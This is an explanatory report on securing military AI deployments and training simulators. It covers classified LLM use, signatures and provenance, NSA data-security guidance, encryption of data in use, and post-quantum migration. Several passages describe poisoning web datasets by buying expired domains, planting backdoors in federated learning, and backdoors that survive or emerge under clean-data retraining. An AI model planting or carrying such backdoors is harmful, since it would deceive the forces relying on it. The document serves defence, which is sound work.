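Most military users of language models have used them at Level 5. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil site opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for that level, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026. The military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and doesn't use it for model training, according to Fortune (2026), but the problem of compilation remains. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had sent GenAI.mil tens of millions of prompts, and anyone who could read them all would learn a great deal about what the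 armed forces were planning.

Use on classified networks is also official. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document covering OpenAI's deployment on a classified network. On 1 May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies whose AI would run at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) adds that some contracts were not yet final and that the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available.

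Level 7 is not on DISA's list, which stops at 6, and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025) leaves missions above Secret to other policies. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. A buyer therefore learns less from a supplier's claim to meet Level 7 than from a claim to meet Level 6.

Training commercial models on classified data would be a much bigger step than running them on classified networks. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning such training. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would learn from the data inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the company's employees would need a clearance to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans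 to train AI models* adds "if true" and relies on the same MIT report as The Decoder, so neither article independently confirms the plan. The official announcement of 1 May covers running AI on classified networks but doesn't mention training it on classified data.

In 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the Army software official, proposed training a language model on verified military data at Level 5 or 6 because she considered models trained on the open internet to be poisoned already. Her plan would improve integrity but weaken confidentiality, since the more a model learns from secret documents, the more it could reveal. The safeguards that The Decoder describes would keep outsiders away from such a model, but they wouldn't stop a cleared user from asking it about a subject that user has no need to know.

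A dispute with one supplier has since shown that keeping secrets out of the weights also makes it easier to change models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to how the military could use its models. By September 2026, about 90% of the classified work that had used them had moved to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A squadron whose tutor retrieves its secrets from a library could switch by connecting the library to a new model and repeating its tests. If the secrets were in the old model's weights, the squadron would have to train the new model from the original documents and make sure that the supplier destroyed every copy of the old one.

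## Encryption, signatures and records of where data came from

If the squadron keeps secrets in a library instead of a model, it still has files to protect, such as manuals, scenarios, recordings and software updates. Encryption hides a file's contents from anyone who doesn't have the key. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different code. A digital signature shows who approved a particular hash. A provenance record shows where the file came from and who changed it, but none of these measures ensures that the file's contents are correct.

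### A scenario file with a false range

Suppose the weapons officer approves a scenario file in which the squadron's missile has a range of 30 kilometres. Software computes the file's hash and signs it with the officer's private key. Before each session, the simulator computes the hash again and checks it against the signature using the officer's public key, which anyone may have.

RSA, an older method that many systems still use, shows how this works. The public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d:

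**signature = hashᵈ mod n**

**the simulator accepts the file if signatureᵉ mod n = hash**

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. In a toy version, n is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. If the file's hash is 4, the signature is 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16. The simulator computes 16³ mod 33 and gets 4, so it accepts the file. If an intruder then changes the range to 36 kilometres and the new hash is 5, the signature still gives 4, so the simulator rejects the file. The intruder can't make a new signature without knowing d.

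Encryption alone might not catch this change. With some older methods, flipping one bit of an encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted one, so an intruder who knew where the range was stored could alter it without being able to read it.

Now suppose a contractor's engineer changed the range from 30 to 36 before the officer saw the file, and the officer missed the change and signed. The hash matches, the signature is genuine, and the simulator accepts the file every day. If a technician later corrects the range to 30, the simulator will reject the corrected file until the officer signs it.

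Provenance records wouldn't expose the false range either, but they would help once somebody questioned it. They might show that a draft of 3 March gave 30, that the engineer changed it to 36 on 9 March without citing a source, and that the officer signed the next day. Staff could then check the engineer's other changes. If each log entry includes the hash of the one before, nobody can rewrite an old entry without being detected. A dishonest engineer could still enter a false source along with the false range.

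### The May 2025 guidance, stage by stage

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners organised *AI Data Security* around six stages in an AI system's life. The table summarises the measures and adds an example of what each could mean for the squadron.

| Stage | Main measures | Example for the squadron |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Work out likely threats, build in security and privacy | Decide who may change scenarios |
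| Collect and process data | Check sources, control access, encrypt, remove data nobody needs | Sign graded flights when they arrive |
| Build the model | Protect the data and the computers used for model training | Keep the scorer's archive read-only |
| Verify and validate | Test security, including by simulated attack | Question the tutor about critical figures |
| Deploy and use | Strict access controls, zero trust, secure connections | Limit what each program may request |
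| Operate and monitor | Watch for breaches, delete data securely, plan for incidents | Keep a trusted copy to go back to |

The agencies then examine the data supply chain, poisoned data and drift. Their best-supported advice on the supply chain concerns large public datasets that are only lists of web addresses. When the domain in an address expires, anybody can buy it and put different content there. NSA reports that about $1,000 often buys enough domains to poison a dataset effectively, and that $60 was enough for one image collection. Wikipedia has a related weakness. It publishes copies of itself at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just beforehand and, by one estimate, poison up to 6.5% of it.

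The list's makers can guard against expired addresses by publishing a hash of each item with the list, so that anyone who downloads the data can discard items that have changed. This check also rejects items with harmless changes, such as resized pictures, and it doesn't help if an item was already poisoned when the list's makers found it.

The agencies also suggest that buyers of a finished model ask its developer to certify that the training data included nothing known to be compromised. A developer could sign this honestly and still deliver a poisoned model, because the certificate doesn't cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

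For poisoned data, the guidance recommends screening, combining several models so that they can outvote a corrupted one, and adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poison. The last method now looks doubtful because of two studies published after the guidance. Clean data hardly weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study, and it caused the hidden backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' study to emerge.

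Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives, which makes an old model less accurate. The agencies' examples include a field that switches from miles to kilometres. They suggest that slow changes are more likely to be drift and sudden ones an attack. That rule might catch an attacker who makes changes quickly, but two false flights added to the scorer's archive each month would look like drift.

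### Which measures rest on evidence

Only six of the 34 works the guidance cites are academic papers. Most of the others are standards and official advice, which describe methods without measuring how well they work. The figures on poisoning web datasets come from an investigation by Carlini and colleagues, and the advice on monitoring drift draws on experiments with medical images. Hashes and signatures hardly need field testing, because their ability to reveal changes follows from the mathematics.

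The guidance cites no measured benefit for signed logs, supplier certificates, combined models or secure areas inside processors. These are sensible precautions, but a squadron that could adopt only two of them couldn't tell from the guidance which to choose. The agencies admit that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor" for which they can't prescribe precise methods.

### At rest, in transit and in use

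Data is *at rest* when it sits on a drive, *in transit* when it crosses a network and *in use* when a processor is working on it. For data at rest, the NSA recommends AES-256, an encryption method with 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to try. Someone who steals the drive can't read the files, but someone who logs in with a pilot's stolen password can, because the computer decrypts them as it would for the pilot. Encryption also makes disposal easier, because destroying the key makes everything on the drive unreadable at once.

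AES-256 can also protect data in transit, usually through TLS. HLA 4 allows users to leave this encryption off, but speed is no longer a reason to do so, since a modern processor can encrypt a position message in about a microsecond.

Data is hardest to protect with encryption while it is in use. The simulator can't calculate where a missile goes unless the processor has the missile's range in unencrypted form, and anyone who controls the computer may be able to copy the range from memory.

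### Three ways to protect data in use

**Confidential computing** uses a processor that keeps part of its memory, called an enclave, encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip. Even the computer's administrator can't normally read the enclave. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, which the squadron can check before sending any secrets.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested this protection in 2024 with language models on Nvidia's H100 chip and found it slowed typical queries by less than 7%. The attacks are more worrying than the slowdown. In 2018, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to read data from Intel's enclaves. In October 2025, another team published TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from newer Intel and AMD machines with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory. This attack requires physical access, so the protection suits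 a well-guarded cloud better than a simulator that an ally keeps in its own building.

**Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. The toy RSA key allows a limited version of this. It encrypts 2 as 2³ mod 33 = 8 and 4 as 4³ mod 33 = 31. Someone who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248 mod 33 = 17, which is the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any combination of addition and multiplication.

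Computing on encrypted data is very slow. In 2016, Chillotti and colleagues cut the time for one encrypted logic operation to just under a tenth of a second, a record. A simulator that draws 60 pictures a second has about 17 milliseconds for each. Even at a thousand times the 2016 speed, it could perform only about 170 operations in a row per picture, roughly enough to add two numbers. Other schemes process thousands of numbers at once, but they suit overnight analysis better than live flight simulation. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who saw the decrypted results from a popular scheme of this kind could recover its key.

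Militaries have another reason to avoid homomorphic encryption in classified systems for now. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists it among the technologies with no generally approved solution for national security systems, which include those that hold classified data.

In **federated learning**, several owners train a model together while each keeps its own data. The term is unrelated to HLA's federations. Two allied squadrons could each improve a scoring model on their own recordings, then send only the changes in its parameters to a server that averages them. For an 8-billion-parameter tutor, each full set of changes would be about 16 gigabytes and take 21 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second.

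The changes can reveal the data behind them. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed pictures and text from such changes. A participant can also send poisoned changes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round. The May 2025 guidance recommends secure multi-party computation, which lets the server add up the changes without access to any individual contribution. This protects the recordings but makes a poisoned contribution harder to spot.

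| | What it protects | Cost | Known weakness | Live simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Data from whoever runs the computer | Under 7% on typical language-model queries | Processor flaws, tapped memory | Probably |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data from the computer itself | Up to 0.1 seconds per operation in 2016 | Some schemes leak keys through results | No |
| Federated learning | Each owner's recordings | Heavy network traffic | Changes leak data or carry poison | Only for model training beforehand |

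If confidential computing slowed a simulator as little as it slowed language models, a calculation that took 10 milliseconds would take 10.7, which leaves time to spare. The flight model would need its own test because it moves data differently from a language model. Ordinary processors are probably enough for a simulator in the squadron's own locked room. None of these methods would detect that the missile's range was wrong.

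### Why long-lived secrets need new encryption now

AES works only if both ends have the same key. They usually agree on one using public-key methods such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. No such computer exists, and NSA doesn't know when one will, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now to decrypt it later. NSA (2026) reports that adversaries are already doing this, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later".

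The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for deciding when to act. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a suitable quantum computer exists. There is a problem if:

**x + y > z**

Suppose the squadron's jet will stay in service for 25 years, replacing the encryption takes 5, and a computer that can break the current encryption arrives in 15. A turn rate sent over the network this year would then become readable ten years before the jet retires. Service life and replacement time add up to 30 years, 15 more than the squadron has, so to be safe it would have had to start replacing the encryption 15 years ago.

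For national security systems, the US deadlines are:

- **1 January 2027:** new purchases must comply with the quantum-resistant standards.
- **31 December 2030:** owners must have phased out equipment that can't support them.
- **31 December 2031:** systems must actually use them.

Each allows stated exceptions. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) applies the last two dates to all the department's systems, including unclassified tutors. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* sets similar dates for important civilian systems.

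The algorithms approved for national security systems are AES-256, ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for signatures. *AI Data Security* cites two standards for quantum-resistant signatures, but one of them, SLH-DSA, is not approved for any use in those systems.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that weakens some of the theory behind them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found no practical danger to the standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations of the algorithm would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The improvement applies as one dimension of the lattice grows, but the standards fix that dimension at 256. Many homomorphic schemes use dimensions in the thousands, so researchers should probably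 check those schemes early.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises those already using the new quantum-resistant algorithms to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on 2 December NSA urged owners of national security systems to adopt such encryption faster. The two pieces of advice are compatible because most of those owners still have older methods to replace, which a quantum computer would break far more easily.

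CIRG and NSA disagree about hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG encourages them, while NSA argued in 2024 that they add complexity and that more products fail through faulty implementation or set-up than through broken mathematics. That argument has been weaker since November, but the squadron has to buy what NSA approves. It can still insist on equipment that can receive replacement algorithms through a software update, which both CIRG and NSA recommend.

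### Old keys in old simulators

RSA's security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is n. In the toy key, n is 33, or 3 × 11. Anyone who knows these factors can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and look for a number d for which 3d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. One such number is 7, the private key.

In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he found with Claude on 19 September. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explains that the work ran on idle graphics processors and that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach of ordinary computers. The cost of the best known general method grows roughly as:

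**exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))**

By this estimate, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit key more than 30 billion times as hard. An organisation with a large data centre could manage a 30-fold increase in computation.

RSA keys of 1,024 bits were normal when many simulators now in service were built. Suppose the squadron's simulator checks software updates with one from 2004. An attacker who factored the key could sign an update that gave the missile a range of 36 kilometres, and the simulator would install it as genuine. The attacker might not need to factor the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a forgery method that is practical at 1,024 bits, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents have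 since reduced the resources needed for both forging and factoring.

Equipment can also stay in use after its keys become easy to break. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes using a desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key from a 1999 web browser. The browser had used the key to verify the identity of websites until its makers removed it in 2002, but removing a key from a simulator may be impossible. NSA warns that the method for checking updates to firmware, the software built into hardware, often can't change for the life of a system. It therefore wants owners to replace firmware signatures first. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning about equipment on sale today.

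The squadron should list every key in its simulators, with its length and whether anyone can replace it. If nobody can replace a key, staff could check each update with a modern signature on a separate computer before installing it. This is a stopgap until they replace the simulator. A longer RSA key would stop today's attacks, but it wouldn't count towards the deadlines.

### Keys when partners join and leave

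Suppose an exercise links 42 sites that broadcast DIS messages encrypted with one shared key. If an ally leaves on the second day, the organisers have to send a new key to the other 41 sites, encrypting each copy with that site's own key, or the ally could go on reading the traffic. The organisers should also change the key when a partner joins, in case the newcomer has recorded earlier messages. With 42 sites, sending the keys is quick, and the main difficulty is getting everyone to switch at the same moment without interrupting a fight.

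Skinner pointed out that a program's connection can stay open after the organisers cancel its access token. Changing the key also shuts out that program. In an encrypted HLA 4 exercise, each federate can have its own connection to the shared software, so the organisers can close one without changing everyone else's keys. In either case, the partner keeps what it has already recorded.

A shared key proves only that a message came from someone in the exercise, so any site could send a false aircraft under another site's name. Signatures would prevent this, but an ML-DSA-87 signature takes up 4,627 bytes, while a basic DIS position message takes up only 144. If 1,000 units each sent one message a second, signing every message would raise the traffic from about 1 megabit per second to 38. Each simulator could instead sign a hash of its messages every few seconds. Staff could then trace a false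 aircraft within seconds, but only after it had appeared on pilots' screens.

Exercise organisers sometimes give partners secret keys in advance to avoid public-key methods. In 2024, the NSA considered this a better short-term protection against quantum computers than untested new algorithms. The Department of War has since ruled it out as a quantum-resistant solution for most commercial equipment, with an exception for some older systems. Exercises that depend on these keys will probably need a new method by the end of 2030.

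Allies may not keep to the American timetable. The Department of War counts a system as quantum-resistant only when nothing along the data's path relies on a vulnerable method. If one ally still used RSA, an eavesdropper could record the traffic on its link and later decrypt everything the organisers had sent to that ally. The organisers could lend the ally approved equipment or send it less sensitive data. If neither was possible, they would have to leave it out of the exercise.
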